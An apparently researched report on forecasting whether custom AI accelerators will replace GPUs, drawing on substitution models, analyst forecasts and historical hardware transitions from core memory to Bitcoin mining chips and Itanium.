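People often confuse the Fisher-Pry curve with the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass wanted to forecast first purchases of durable goods such as televisions:

rate of adoption = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who already own the product. The coefficient p is the rate at which people buy independently of others, and q measures how strongly existing owners influence the rest. Typical yearly values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, sales peak about six years after launch and then fall, because most eventual buyers already have the product.

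When p is zero, the Bass model produces the same S-curve as the Fisher-Pry model, but it counts people who have made a first purchase, while the Fisher-Pry model divides each year's sales between the old and new technologies. The new technology's sales therefore needn't fall once it has taken over. The Fisher-Pry model suits cloud companies' accelerator purchases better because they buy every quarter. The Bass model could describe how many companies have designed their own chip, though a smooth curve would be a poor guide with so few candidates.

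### Are custom accelerators taking over from GPUs?

In September 2026, JPMorgan forecast that custom accelerators would make up 41% of AI accelerator units in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 55% in 2028, according to a Chinese news report by 李, *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*. That is 0.69 custom accelerators for every GPU in 2026 and 1.17 in 2027. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.69, so a, the natural logarithm of that factor, is 0.52. Another year of the same growth would bring the ratio to 1.98 in 2028, a share of 66% rather than the 55% JPMorgan forecast.

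| Year | JPMorgan's forecast | Fisher-Pry curve through 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% | 41% |
| 2027 | 54% | 54% |
| 2028 | 55% | 66% |
| 2029 | | 77% |
| 2031 | | 91% |

Rounding in the bank's figures can't explain the gap, because it would only put the 2028 result between about 65% and 68%. JPMorgan forecasts one large shift in 2027 followed by a stable split, so custom chips overtake GPUs but don't keep gaining share.

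There are good reasons to expect custom chips and GPUs to split the market. JPMorgan thinks that cloud companies design chips mainly to run particular workloads more cheaply and to depend less on GPU suppliers, and they can do both while still buying GPUs. Slower growth would also make it harder for custom chips to gain more share. The bank expects cloud companies' capital spending to rise by only 9% in 2028, from $1.41 trillion to $1.54 trillion. If accelerator units grew at that rate too, GPU makers would sell about a fifth fewer units than in 2027 if custom chips had a 66% share, but 7% more if they had 55%.

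The bank may also be less sure about 2028. An analyst with detailed production plans for one year and only rough ones for the next will often leave the share unchanged. But JPMorgan has some evidence about later years, because Broadcom's agreement to supply Google's TPUs runs from 2026 to 2031, with revenue rising every year.

JPMorgan later raised its forecast for custom chips' share of 2027 accelerator shipments by two points to 56%, according to 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. The share was 32% in 2025. The revision came in under a month and was twice the change the bank had forecast for the whole of 2028. The forecast also depends on few decisions. JPMorgan expects 26.4 million accelerators to ship in 2027, of which 9.5 million would be TPUs, nearly two-thirds of all the custom ones. Smooth substitution curves make most sense when thousands of buyers decide separately, but here a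 change of plan at Google could raise or lower the custom share.

The research firm Omdia expects custom accelerators to overtake GPUs a year later, in 2028, with shipments of 10.5 million against 10.1 million, according to 第一财经's *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026). Omdia's total of 20.6 million chips for 2028 is lower than JPMorgan's for 2027, so the two forecasters are probably counting different things. For example, Omdia puts chips that Huawei, Groq and Cerebras sell to outside buyers in a separate category, and an analyst who counted them as custom would get an earlier date from the same sales. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* also gives 2028 as the date, but forecasts more than 15 million custom accelerators that year.

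Older forecasts varied as much. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) assumed that custom chips would rise from 30% of accelerators in 2023 to over 50% by 2028, which still looks reasonable. TechInsights' *Narrative*, a review of the market at the end of 2024, expected custom chips to catch up with GPUs by 2026. By JPMorgan's figures, that was about a year too early.

Omdia expects GPUs to lead in revenue until 2032, because they cost much more and their prices are still rising. The Fisher-Pry equation gives a rough check on this. If the price ratio stays constant, revenue crosses over later than units by

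delay = ln(price ratio) / a

At the prices used earlier, $37,000 for a GPU and $11,700 for a custom accelerator, the price ratio is 3.2. With a at 0.52, the delay is 2.2 years, so a crossing in units in 2028 would put the crossing in revenue around 2030. A delay of four years or more would require a slower takeover or a wider price gap. Omdia's forecast is therefore much more favorable to Nvidia than its unit count suggests, because a revenue forecast based on units alone would have custom accelerators overtaking Nvidia years too soon.

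### When a specialised chip is worth designing

The Fisher-Pry equation doesn't explain why anyone switches. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, built a model of the choice between a general-purpose processor and a chip designed for one kind of work. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could instead buy a series of general ones, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying if its speed-up is at least

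((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

where λ is the yearly improvement of the general chip and T is the number of years for which the specialised chip must run before the two choices cost the same. The expression is the general chip's average performance over those years, relative to where it started. T depends on how many specialised chips share the design cost:

T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

Here m is how long buyers keep a general chip, F is the fixed cost of the specialised design, N is the number made, and κ is the cost of making one more chip of either kind. Thompson and Spanuth use 4 years for m, $30 million for F and $50 for κ. They assume that design costs add $50 to each general chip, bringing its cost to $100, and that both makers charge the same percentage markup.

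Suppose a company makes a million specialised chips. Each costs $80, including $30 for design. That is 80% of the cost of a general chip, so T is 3.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over 3.2 years is twice what it was at the start. The specialised chip must therefore be at least twice as fast as a general chip was at the start.

The performance per dollar of general processors improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, according to US government data. The table gives the number of chips needed to break even at each rate.

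| Speed-up from specialising | General chip improves 48% a year | General chip improves 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the spread of specialised hardware mainly to slower progress in general-purpose processors, which makes a specialised chip viable at a much smaller volume.

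The right-hand column is too optimistic, though. At 27,000 chips, each carries about $1,100 of design cost and T comes to 46 years, which is longer than anyone runs a chip. If a buyer kept both kinds for the same few years, a chip that cost 11.6 times as much and ran 10 times as fast would be a bad purchase. With equal service lives, a twofold speed-up would need about 200,000 chips to break even, compared with 81,000 in the table.

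The model also fits today's accelerators awkwardly. Thompson and Spanuth counted the GPU as a specialised chip because they were comparing it with ordinary processors. Compared with a TPU, the GPU is the general-purpose chip, and its progress isn't slowing the way that of ordinary processors did. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 49% a year, almost exactly the rate that made specialisation so hard in 2000 to 2004. The rise of custom accelerators must therefore have some other cause.

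Volume partly explains why Google can justify designing its own chip, and Nvidia's prices probably explain the rest. At Epoch AI's prices, matching the peak 8-bit speed of one $11,700 TPUv7 would take roughly $34,000 of B200s, so Google saves about $22,000 per chip. If design and software cost $1 billion (an assumed round number), Google would break even at about 45,000 chips, or 0.5% of the 9.5 million that JPMorgan expects in 2027. If Nvidia halved its prices, the break-even would rise to about 190,000 chips, which would still be easy for Google to reach but hard for a small cloud company. At a third of today's price, the B200s would be cheaper than the TPU, and Google could not recover the $1 billion at any volume.

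Thompson and Spanuth's model assumes equal markups, so it leaves out Nvidia's larger profit margin. Nvidia could take back some of the market by cutting prices, without any new technology. It has little reason to do so while chips are scarce, but it might in a glut. Custom chips could then lose market share, which the Fisher-Pry curve doesn't allow for.

When general chips improve quickly, a rival's development time also matters more. A next-generation chip takes two to three years to develop, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). At 49% a year, a GPU's performance per dollar grows to 2.2 to 3.3 times its starting level in that time, so a start-up's design that is twice as good as today's GPU may no longer be competitive when it is finished.

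### Software and other complementary parts

Buyers also have to rewrite their programs. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. In their model, the break-even volume rises in proportion to the fixed cost. Adding $500 million to the $30 million design cost would raise the break-even volume for a twofold speed-up from 1 million chips to nearly 18 million.

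The cost of rewriting software slows movement in both directions, because a company that has rewritten its software for a custom chip would have to pay again to go back. Counterpoint Research warns that large cloud companies must do a lot of software work before their own chips save power or money. If AI coding tools make rewriting cheap, switching in either direction will become easier, and buyers may change suppliers more often in response to price.

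Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied such delays in lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on wafers. They examined ten new generations of machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Some took over from the previous generation in about three years and others never did, even though every one could print finer features than the generation it challenged, which customers badly wanted.

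Adner and Kapoor explain the difference with two factors. One is whether the new machine needed new complementary parts, which the chipmaker has to combine with it. In lithography these are the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Adner and Kapoor counted the main trade journal's articles about mask and resist problems, and classed a generation as difficult if it had more than the average of 4.6. They also interviewed 32 industry experts, who agreed with the classification.

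The other factor is how much the old technology could still improve. They measured this by comparing the best old-technology machine on sale when the new technology arrived with the best old-technology machine sold later. The table shows how long each new generation took, from its first sale, to pass the old one in yearly market share.

| | Old machine improved little | Old machine improved a lot |
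|---|---|---|
| Few new complementary parts needed | 3 years on average (4 cases) | 7 years (1 case) |
| Major new complementary parts needed | No takeover (2 cases) | Over 11 years on average (3 cases) |

One of the slow cases was a machine that used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists didn't work well with the new light. Research papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off only as chemists solved it. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the older machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500. The new machine therefore had to compete with better machines than the ones it was designed to replace, and it took 11 years to overtake them.

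Old technologies improve for several reasons when new ones threaten to replace them. When Nikon launched a new generation of machine, its rival Canon enlarged the lenses on the old one. In another case, research on lens materials for a new machine also produced better lenses for the existing machine. When a new generation was clearly going to be late, the whole industry moved research money back to the old one so that chips could keep improving on schedule.

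The study covers only one industry, and one of its four cells contains a single case. Adner and Kapoor had predicted that new technologies in the lower-left cell would take over suddenly once their problems were solved, but neither of the two in that cell did, because a third kind of machine arrived first. Their measure of improvement may also be partly circular. If buyers abandon an old machine within three years, its makers stop working on it, and it will seem to have had little room to improve. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they measured how much the old machines improved, not how much they could have.

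The result for complementary parts seems more reliable, since most of the mask and resist problems could be seen before the sales figures. Custom accelerators already have most of the complementary parts they need. They use the same HBM, packaging and factories as GPUs, and mainly lack software. But GPUs are still improving quickly, which would put this contest in the right-hand column, where the old and new technologies coexisted for 7 to 11 years or more. Google began using TPUs in 2015, so if custom accelerators pass GPUs in 2027, they will have taken about 12 years. A chip that also required a new kind of memory or a new manufacturing process would probably take longer.

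### The hardware lottery

AI models are also a complement to the chips, and researchers design them on the chips they have. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, and the field didn't widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

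Hooker thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps aren't matrix multiplications. Chip designers have little reason to support such alternatives, because a new chip is profitable only if the use it was designed for lasts more than about three years. They therefore design for models that already make money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Chips built around the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it over several steps.

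One reason to expect today's accelerators to last is that researchers choose models that run well on them, companies deploy those models, and designers build the next chips for the same models. For a new kind of chip to be adopted, either it has to run transformers better than a GPU does or a different kind of model has to become popular.

But it is hard to show that hardware decided any particular case because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on other chips. Capsule networks may have failed because they weren't very good. Neural networks lacked large sets of training data until about 2010, so better chips in 1990 might not have helped much. Some ideas may also win because of how they are tested. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper, argues that the choice of benchmarks can make a method look superior, after which more researchers tune it and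 its results really do improve.

Hardware also changes in response to research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that don't yet exist, partly to create a market for them. Hooker expected designers to add support for methods their chips handled badly at the time, such as storing numbers with fewer bits, and they have since added 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In her main example, the idea that lost at first eventually succeeded, on hardware that wasn't made for it. The hardware lottery seems able to delay an idea for decades, but much less able to stop one permanently. It makes a change in accelerator design less likely in the next few years, but it is weak evidence about the late 2030s.

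### What the models can forecast

These models work best when a takeover is well under way. The Fisher-Pry curve through JPMorgan's 2026 and 2027 figures gives a custom share of 29% for 2025, close to the bank's figure of 32%. Someone planning packaging capacity for 2027 could reasonably rely on the curve.

The same curve is almost useless at the beginning. If a new kind of chip has 1% of sales one year and 2% the next, the curve reaches 50% about five and a half years later. But those shares could be rounded. If the true shares were 1.4% and 1.6%, it would take 30 years, and if they were 0.6% and 2.4%, it would take less than three. For a chip with no sales, the equation has no solution, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero.

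Forecasters also can't use the curve to tell a takeover from a stable split until the share stops rising. Both forecasts in the first table give custom accelerators 54% in 2027, so that year's sales won't settle the question. Whether the share is nearer 55% or 66% in 2028 will be the evidence, but by then chipmakers will have built much of the capacity that depended on the answer.

Thompson and Spanuth's model gives the conditions under which a switch would pay, but not the date, and those conditions can change as soon as Nvidia changes its prices. Adner and Kapoor's approach is a little more useful for technologies that haven't started to take over, because it can sometimes rule out an early takeover. In their example, they didn't know when hydrogen fuel cells would be good enough for cars, but they could be fairly sure that hydrogen cars wouldn't replace petrol ones soon, because a network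 of hydrogen stations would take decades to build. A forecaster can likewise ask which of a new accelerator's software, memory and factories is furthest from ready, and how long that one will take.

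## Dominant computing hardware that was replaced

Computer buyers have taken between a few months and about ten years to abandon a dominant kind of hardware. The length depends on the starting point chosen, since most replacement technologies existed for years before anyone sold a version that could do the old hardware's job. The fairest starting point is usually the release of the first product good enough to compete, and the natural endpoint is the year in which the new technology made up most purchases.

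### Magnetic cores to memory chips

From the mid-1950s, most computers kept their working data in magnetic cores, tiny rings of ferrite threaded on wires. Each ring stored one bit as the direction of its magnetisation. Bell (1978), in *Technology Push*, writes that cores dominated for about 15 years despite several competing technologies. Memory chips, which store bits in transistors, eventually replaced cores, so the device technology itself changed.

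*The Intel 1103* (Sideris, 1973) reports that in 1968, the year Intel was founded, many people predicted that semiconductor memory would be a $500 million market in the 1970s. Dataquest's *Semiconductor Memory Markets* (1977) puts sales at $579 million in 1976, so the prediction was about right.

Intel's 1103, a 1,024-bit memory chip launched in 1970, was the first serious competitor to magnetic-core memory. It was awkward to use because its stored charge leaked away and had to be refreshed constantly, and it depended on three precisely timed signals. "They hate it, but they use it," joked Intel's sales manager, Mike Markkula. Small manufacturers adopted it quickly, but large ones took time to evaluate it, and shipments of mainframes that used it did not begin to build up until mid-1972. By 1973 its price had fallen from $60 to $4.

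Sources disagree about when semiconductor memory overtook magnetic-core memory. The University of Amsterdam's *Core memory* says their prices met in 1974, while Dataquest says the prices of complete memory systems met in late 1975. The Computer History Museum says semiconductor memory became dominant around 1980. *Core memory* also cites a 1976 textbook that reported that 95% of main memories still used cores and that manufacturers worldwide made 20 to 30 billion cores a year.

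The confusion probably comes from mixing up new sales and the installed base. Dataquest's unit estimates imply that chipmakers sold about 9 billion bits of read-write memory in 1973 and 54 billion in 1975. If the world also made 25 billion bits of magnetic-core memory in each year, chips' share of new bits rose from 27% to 68% and passed half in about 1974. Most computers in service then could still have had core memory.

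The estimate of core production may be too low, since Digital (1998), a computer maker, says it alone was making 30 billion cores a year by the mid-1970s. But even if the world made 100 billion a year, memory chips would have passed cores by 1976. Chips therefore overtook cores four to six years after the 1103, or about ten years after the first commercial memory chips, which the Computer History Museum's *1970* dates to 1965.

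Someone who knew the price trends for core memory and memory chips could have made a good guess at when chips would match cores on price. Core memory became about 19% cheaper each year, and Dataquest's figures imply that memory chips became about 36% cheaper each year between 1971 and 1977. At those rates, a chip-based system that matched the price of cores in late 1975 would have cost about three times as much as cores in late 1970.

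Cheaper memory greatly increased demand. Dataquest estimates that customers bought 6.6 billion bits of semiconductor memory in 1971 and 350 billion in 1976. IBM, a leading user of magnetic-core memory, switched to semiconductors early and quickly became the world's largest maker of semiconductor memory, according to the Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays*. Specialist core makers did worse. One of the largest, Electronic Memories & Magnetics, also tried selling chips, but by 1976 had only 2% of the market for MOS memory, the main type, compared with Intel's 25%.

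Bell thinks magnetic-core memory lost because companies put more effort into developing semiconductors. He argues that an old technology that keeps improving is hard to displace because its makers have invested so much in understanding it. GPUs now have that advantage over most possible successors.

### Bipolar to CMOS chips in IBM mainframes

IBM's large mainframes of the 1980s used bipolar transistors, which were fast but drew current all the time. CMOS transistors, the kind in nearly every chip today, draw most of their current only when they switch. They were slower at first but became faster as they shrank, and designers could fit far more of them on a chip.

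IBM launched its first large CMOS mainframes in 1994. Their processors were much slower than IBM's best bipolar ones, so IBM linked many of them together. Hitachi launched a machine with faster, partly bipolar processors in 1995 and won customers whose work was hard to divide among many processors. IBM had stopped developing new bipolar mainframes, so CMOS probably accounted for most of the capacity it sold by about 1996. Its CMOS processors roughly matched its old bipolar ones in 1997 and clearly beat them in 1998.

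The change from bipolar to CMOS chips was quick, partly because customers could keep their programs. It also greatly reduced the number of chips and the power needed. In IBM's own comparison, a top bipolar system had about 5,000 chips and needed roughly 150 kilowatts, while a CMOS system had 31 chips and needed about 5 kilowatts.

Some forecasters expected mainframes to disappear. The columnist Stewart Alsop predicted in 1991 that the last one would be unplugged on 15 March 1996. IBM instead kept making mainframes but changed the type of transistor they used.

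Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive at the time, reports in his 2002 memoir, *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?*, that the mainframe capacity customers installed fell by 15% in 1993, then grew every year. His growth rates imply about nine times as much in 2000 as in 1993. Over roughly the same seven years, the price of a unit of processing fell by 96%. Together, these figures suggest that revenue from this capacity fell by more than 60%, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted the rapid growth in demand for computing and still badly overestimated sales.

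IBM survived the transition. Hitachi and Amdahl, which sold mainframes that ran IBM's software, left the business around 2000.

### Vector supercomputers to clusters

The fastest computers of the 1980s were vector machines, whose processors applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Companies such as Cray Research custom-designed these processors and sold them in small numbers. Microprocessors were slower, but personal computer buyers paid for their development. The switch to microprocessors changed the whole system as well as the processor design, because hundreds of microprocessors had to do the work of a few vector processors.

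Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted in a 1989 talk about the "attack of the killer micros" that microprocessors would replace vector supercomputers. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of vector machines, was sceptical, and is said to have asked whether a farmer would rather plough a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, began in June 1993, when about two-thirds of the systems on it used vector processors. That share fell below half by the mid-1990s. The first machines to replace vector systems were mostly purpose-built systems with many microprocessors and special links between them.

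Clusters, which connect ordinary computers through a network, took longer. NASA researchers built an influential early one, Beowulf, in 1994 from 16 Intel processors. Clusters made up 208 of the TOP500 systems in November 2003 and 291 in June 2004, a majority ten years after Beowulf. The list counts machines in service, so clusters probably made up most new purchases a little earlier. Scientists had to divide their programs into parts that exchanged messages, which was slow work.

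Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine built by NEC, still led the TOP500 list of supercomputers from June 2002 to June 2004. A forecaster who looked only at first place would have missed the decline of vector machines further down the list.

The combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list grew roughly 700-fold between June 1993 and June 2004. Cray Research, the old leader, had built 205 of the 500 systems on the first list but did not share much in this growth. Silicon Graphics bought the company in 1996. A smaller company later bought the business, took the Cray name and built successful microprocessor machines.

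### CPUs to GPUs for neural networks

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for general computing on GPUs, in 2007. Intel had good reason to doubt CUDA's importance. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, said in 2008 that programming models such as CUDA would be "interesting footnotes in the history of computing annals". Two years later, Intel researchers compared a GPU with a CPU on 14 kinds of calculation in a paper on the "100X GPU vs. CPU myth". With well-written code on both chips, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average.

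That was a useful correction to exaggerated claims, but a poor guide to how GPUs would perform on neural networks. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in less than a week. It won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By Nvidia's count, entries that used GPUs rose from four that year to 110 in 2014. GPUs therefore took over the training of image networks about two years after AlexNet, or seven years after CUDA.

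Inference moved away from CPUs more slowly than training did. Facebook's engineers wrote in 2018 that the company still relied heavily on CPUs to run its trained models, which were small enough for ordinary servers. Intel said in 2016 that its processors were in 97% of servers used for machine learning, but this doesn't show how much of the work ran on CPUs, because a server with several GPUs usually contained an Intel CPU as well.

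As spending on neural-network hardware grew, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $339 million in the year to January 2016 to $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024. Intel's data-centre business had revenue of about $16 billion in both 2015 and 2023, so it missed nearly all of the growth. Someone watching only Intel's sales would not have seen for years that GPUs were replacing CPUs for neural networks, because customers kept buying CPUs for other work.

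### Bitcoin mining, from CPUs to dedicated chips

Of these cases, Bitcoin mining replaced its dominant hardware fastest, because the calculation never changes. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record. A miner takes an 80-byte summary of the block and applies a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, twice. The result, called a hash, is effectively a random number. If it is below a target, the miner wins newly issued coins. Otherwise, the miner changes a counter in the summary and tries again.

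The network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that someone finds a block about every ten minutes. It publishes a "difficulty" number, from which anyone can estimate the combined speed of all miners:

hashes per second = difficulty × 2³² ÷ 600

This makes it possible to follow the takeover without sales figures. The table gives the energy use of typical hardware at each stage. The CPU and GPU figures are approximate because energy use depended on software and settings.

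| Hardware | Example | Joules per trillion hashes | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, 2009–2010 | Intel Core i7-920 | 6,500,000 | |
| GPU, 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 5870 | 470,000 | 14 times |
| Programmable chips, 2011 | ZTEX 1.15y | 31,000 | 15 times |
| First dedicated chips, 2013 | ASICMiner Block Erupter | 7,440 | 4 times |
| Dedicated chips, late 2013 | Bitmain Antminer S1 | 2,000 | 4 times |
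| Dedicated chips, 2016 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 98 | 20 times |
| Dedicated chips, 2026 | Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd | 9 | 11 times |

The ZTEX and 2026 figures come from MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*. That page also lists the Block Erupter at 7.44 million joules per trillion hashes, but the device's specifications of 2.5 watts and 336 million hashes a second give 7,440. Mining chips have therefore become about 830 times as efficient since mid-2013, rather than the 827,000 times implied by the page's figure.

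**CPUs to GPUs.** Bitcoin's founding paper described mining as "one-CPU-one-vote". In December 2009, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, asked users to "postpone the GPU arms race". But a programmer named Laszlo Hanyecz was mining with GPUs by spring 2010, and GPU mining code became public that October, according to The Next Web (2018).

GPUs suited Bitcoin mining because every attempt is independent, so thousands can run at once. The University of New Mexico's lecture slides *Bitcoin Mining* add that GPUs had useful instructions for handling individual bits and that one CPU could control several GPUs. Miners could also tolerate errors. Running a GPU 50% faster than its rated speed yielded 5% more correct results even if 30% of all results were wrong.

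Colwell, a blogger, writes that the Bitcoin network's speed rose by 130,000% by the end of 2010, to about 100 billion hashes a second. Reaching that speed would have taken about 5,000 fast CPUs but only 260 GPUs. GPUs had probably replaced CPUs in well under a year. An average GPU cost only about twice as much as an average CPU, according to CoinDesk (2020).

Bitcoin miners first used field-programmable gate arrays, which buyers can rewire electronically for a particular calculation, around June 2011. CoinDesk reports an estimate that these chips were twice as fast as the best GPU. But the ZTEX board needed four of them to reach about 860 million hashes a second, roughly the speed of one high-end graphics card with two GPUs. Their main advantage was energy efficiency. They were harder to set up than GPUs and had little resale value to gamers. They probably never did most of the mining, because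 dedicated chips arrived about 19 months later.

The first chips built only for Bitcoin mining reached customers in January 2013. ASICMiner's chip was four times as efficient as the chips on the ZTEX board, even though its 130-nanometre process was about three generations older. Older processes are cheap to design for, which helped small start-ups enter the market. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early Bitcoin users organised and financed the new industry themselves.

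The Bitcoin network computed about 21 trillion hashes a second at the start of 2013 and over 110 trillion in early June. Some of that growth came from GPUs added as bitcoin prices rose, but dedicated mining chips probably did more than half of the network's hashing by then, within five months of the first delivery. By late December the network computed about 8,500 trillion hashes a second, about 400 times the January rate.

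In January 2013, a GPU doing 400 million hashes a second earned about 91 cents a day mining bitcoin and used 45 cents of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners then shared about 3,600 new bitcoins a day, worth around $13.50 each. In late December a bitcoin was worth about $700, but the same GPU earned only 12 cents a day, less than the cost of its electricity, because its share of the network's computing power had fallen so far.

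Mining chips improved rapidly until they reached the newest manufacturing processes. Efficiency rose 20-fold in less than three years between the S1 and the S9, as designers moved from 55 to 16 nanometres. Over the next ten years it rose about 11-fold, or 27% a year. Much of the early progress therefore came from a one-time catch-up with the newest processes.

The total computing used for Bitcoin mining grew throughout, as the coins that miners were competing for rose in value. This demand was unusual because the extra computing did not process more transactions. The network finds a block about every ten minutes however fast the chips are, so extra hashes only make it harder to attack.

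Losing the Bitcoin mining market did little harm to Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the makers of programmable chips, since they had many other customers. Several pioneers of dedicated mining chips failed, including HashFast, CoinTerra and KnCMiner, which all entered bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016. Bitmain, founded in 2013, became the largest supplier.

### How closely neural networks resemble mining

Neural networks, like mining, repeat a simple operation an enormous number of times, and much of the work can run in parallel. Both tolerate some imprecision, and large buyers in both markets care about electricity and will switch hardware to save it.

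But a mining chip needs almost no memory, because its entire input is 80 bytes, and it hardly needs to communicate with other chips. AI accelerators depend heavily on memory and communication, so improving only the arithmetic will help much less in AI than in mining.

The calculations that AI chips perform also keep changing. Since 2012, researchers have moved from image networks like AlexNet to transformers, and from 32-bit numbers to much narrower formats. AI-chip designers therefore can't count on a fixed calculation the way designers of Bitcoin-mining chips can. Changing Bitcoin's hash function would need broad agreement among its users and would make every miner's equipment worthless, so a mining-chip designer can safely assume that it will be the same in five years.

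Perhaps the most important difference between Bitcoin mining and AI is how GPU makers responded to them. At January 2013 prices, the world's Bitcoin miners together earned about $18 million a year, far too little to make AMD or Nvidia redesign a GPU. AI became valuable enough for Nvidia to add matrix units, so its GPUs now contain much of the specialised hardware that a rival would offer. The first dedicated mining chips were about 60 times as efficient as a GPU, whereas Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same peak 8-bit speed per watt.

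Mining is therefore best treated as an extreme case. It would be a closer guide to AI hardware if companies ran one AI model unchanged for many years, because chipmakers could then design a chip around that model.

### The five cases compared

| Takeover | Level of hardware form | First competitive product to majority | Amount of computing or memory | Old leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores to memory chips | Device technology | 4–6 years (1970 to 1974–1976) | Grew | IBM switched and led; specialist core makers declined |
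| Bipolar to CMOS in mainframes | Device technology | About 2 years (1994 to 1996) | Grew, but revenue probably fell | IBM survived; Hitachi and Amdahl left |
| Vector machines to clusters | Processor design and whole system | 10 years (1994 to 2004) | Grew about 700-fold | Cray Research lost its independence |
| CPUs to GPUs for training | Processor design | 7 years (2007 to 2014), or 2 from AlexNet | Grew | Intel survived but lost the lead |
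| GPUs to dedicated mining chips | Processor design | Under 6 months (2013) | Grew about 400-fold in a year | GPU makers survived on other sales |

These five cases are famous because the new technology won, so they can't show how likely a challenger is to win. Cases where the old technology stayed dominant would give a very different impression. The dates are also partly a matter of judgement, as the two figures for GPUs show.

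With that caution, the amount of software that users had to rewrite seems to explain much of the difference in how quickly hardware was replaced. IBM's customers kept their programs, and mining software was tiny. Scientists had to reorganise large programs for clusters, and that transition took the longest. Companies that depend on CUDA are in between, though most of them write their models in higher-level software that can also run on other chips.

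Demand for computing grew in all five cases, which helps in forecasting total capacity but is less useful for forecasting revenue, as IBM's mainframes show. Growth did not protect the old leaders either. The ones that did well either adopted the new technology early, as IBM did twice, or had other products to sell. Nvidia could adopt new technology early, and it has already bought its way into on-chip memory through the Groq deal. But it could not easily rely on other products, because most of its revenue now comes from AI data centres.

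All the winners were silicon chips, and most used types of transistor and factory that sales of other products had already paid for. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence about a switch from GPUs to another silicon design, but they provide very little evidence about how long photonic chips would take to replace silicon.

If a new design took two years to replace today's accelerators, as happened in IBM's mainframes, the change would be too slow to invalidate most forecasts for 2027, because buyers have already ordered much of that year's hardware. It could easily invalidate a forecast for 2030, even if the new design isn't on sale yet.

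## Replacements that were forecast and failed or came late

Forecasters have also predicted hardware changes that never came or came decades late. Believing such a forecast can do as much harm as missing a real change. For example, the computer makers Compaq and Silicon Graphics stopped developing their own processors because they expected Intel's Itanium to win.

### Itanium

In June 1994 Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced that they would design a new kind of processor together. Intel's x86 processors, the standard in personal computers, handled 32 bits at a time, which made it awkward to use more than about 4 billion bytes of memory. Large business computers needed more, and mostly ran on 64-bit processors that IBM, Sun Microsystems, HP and others designed for their own machines. The new processor, Itanium, would be a 64-bit chip that any computer maker could buy.

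The technical case was good. As a program runs, an ordinary processor works out which instructions depend on each other's results, so that it can carry out the independent ones at the same time. The circuits for this were becoming very complicated. HP's engineers wanted to give the job to the compiler, the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions, and use the silicon for calculation. When HP compared two simulated designs in 1993, the one that relied on the compiler was more than twice as fast.

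HP and Intel also had commercial reasons for backing Itanium. HP thought it could no longer afford to develop processors alone. Intel wanted to bring mass production and rapid improvement to corporate data centres (Markoff and Lohr, 2002, *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy*). Intel and industry analysts expected Itanium to win the market for large servers first, then cheaper x86 servers, and eventually personal computers.

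Itanium reached the market in 2001, about four years late and after an estimated $5 billion of spending. The first version was slower than Intel's own 32-bit Pentium chips. A compiler can't determine in advance how long each piece of data will take to arrive from memory, but an ordinary processor can rearrange its work while it waits. Ordinary processors had also improved a lot during the delay.

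Software was the bigger problem. Existing x86 programs ran badly on Itanium, so developers had to rewrite or at least recompile them. EEJournal's *Too Big to Fail* (2011) claims that Intel deliberately made x86 programs slow to give customers a reason to switch. But the designers had also cut down the x86 circuits because the chip was too big, so the motive is unclear.

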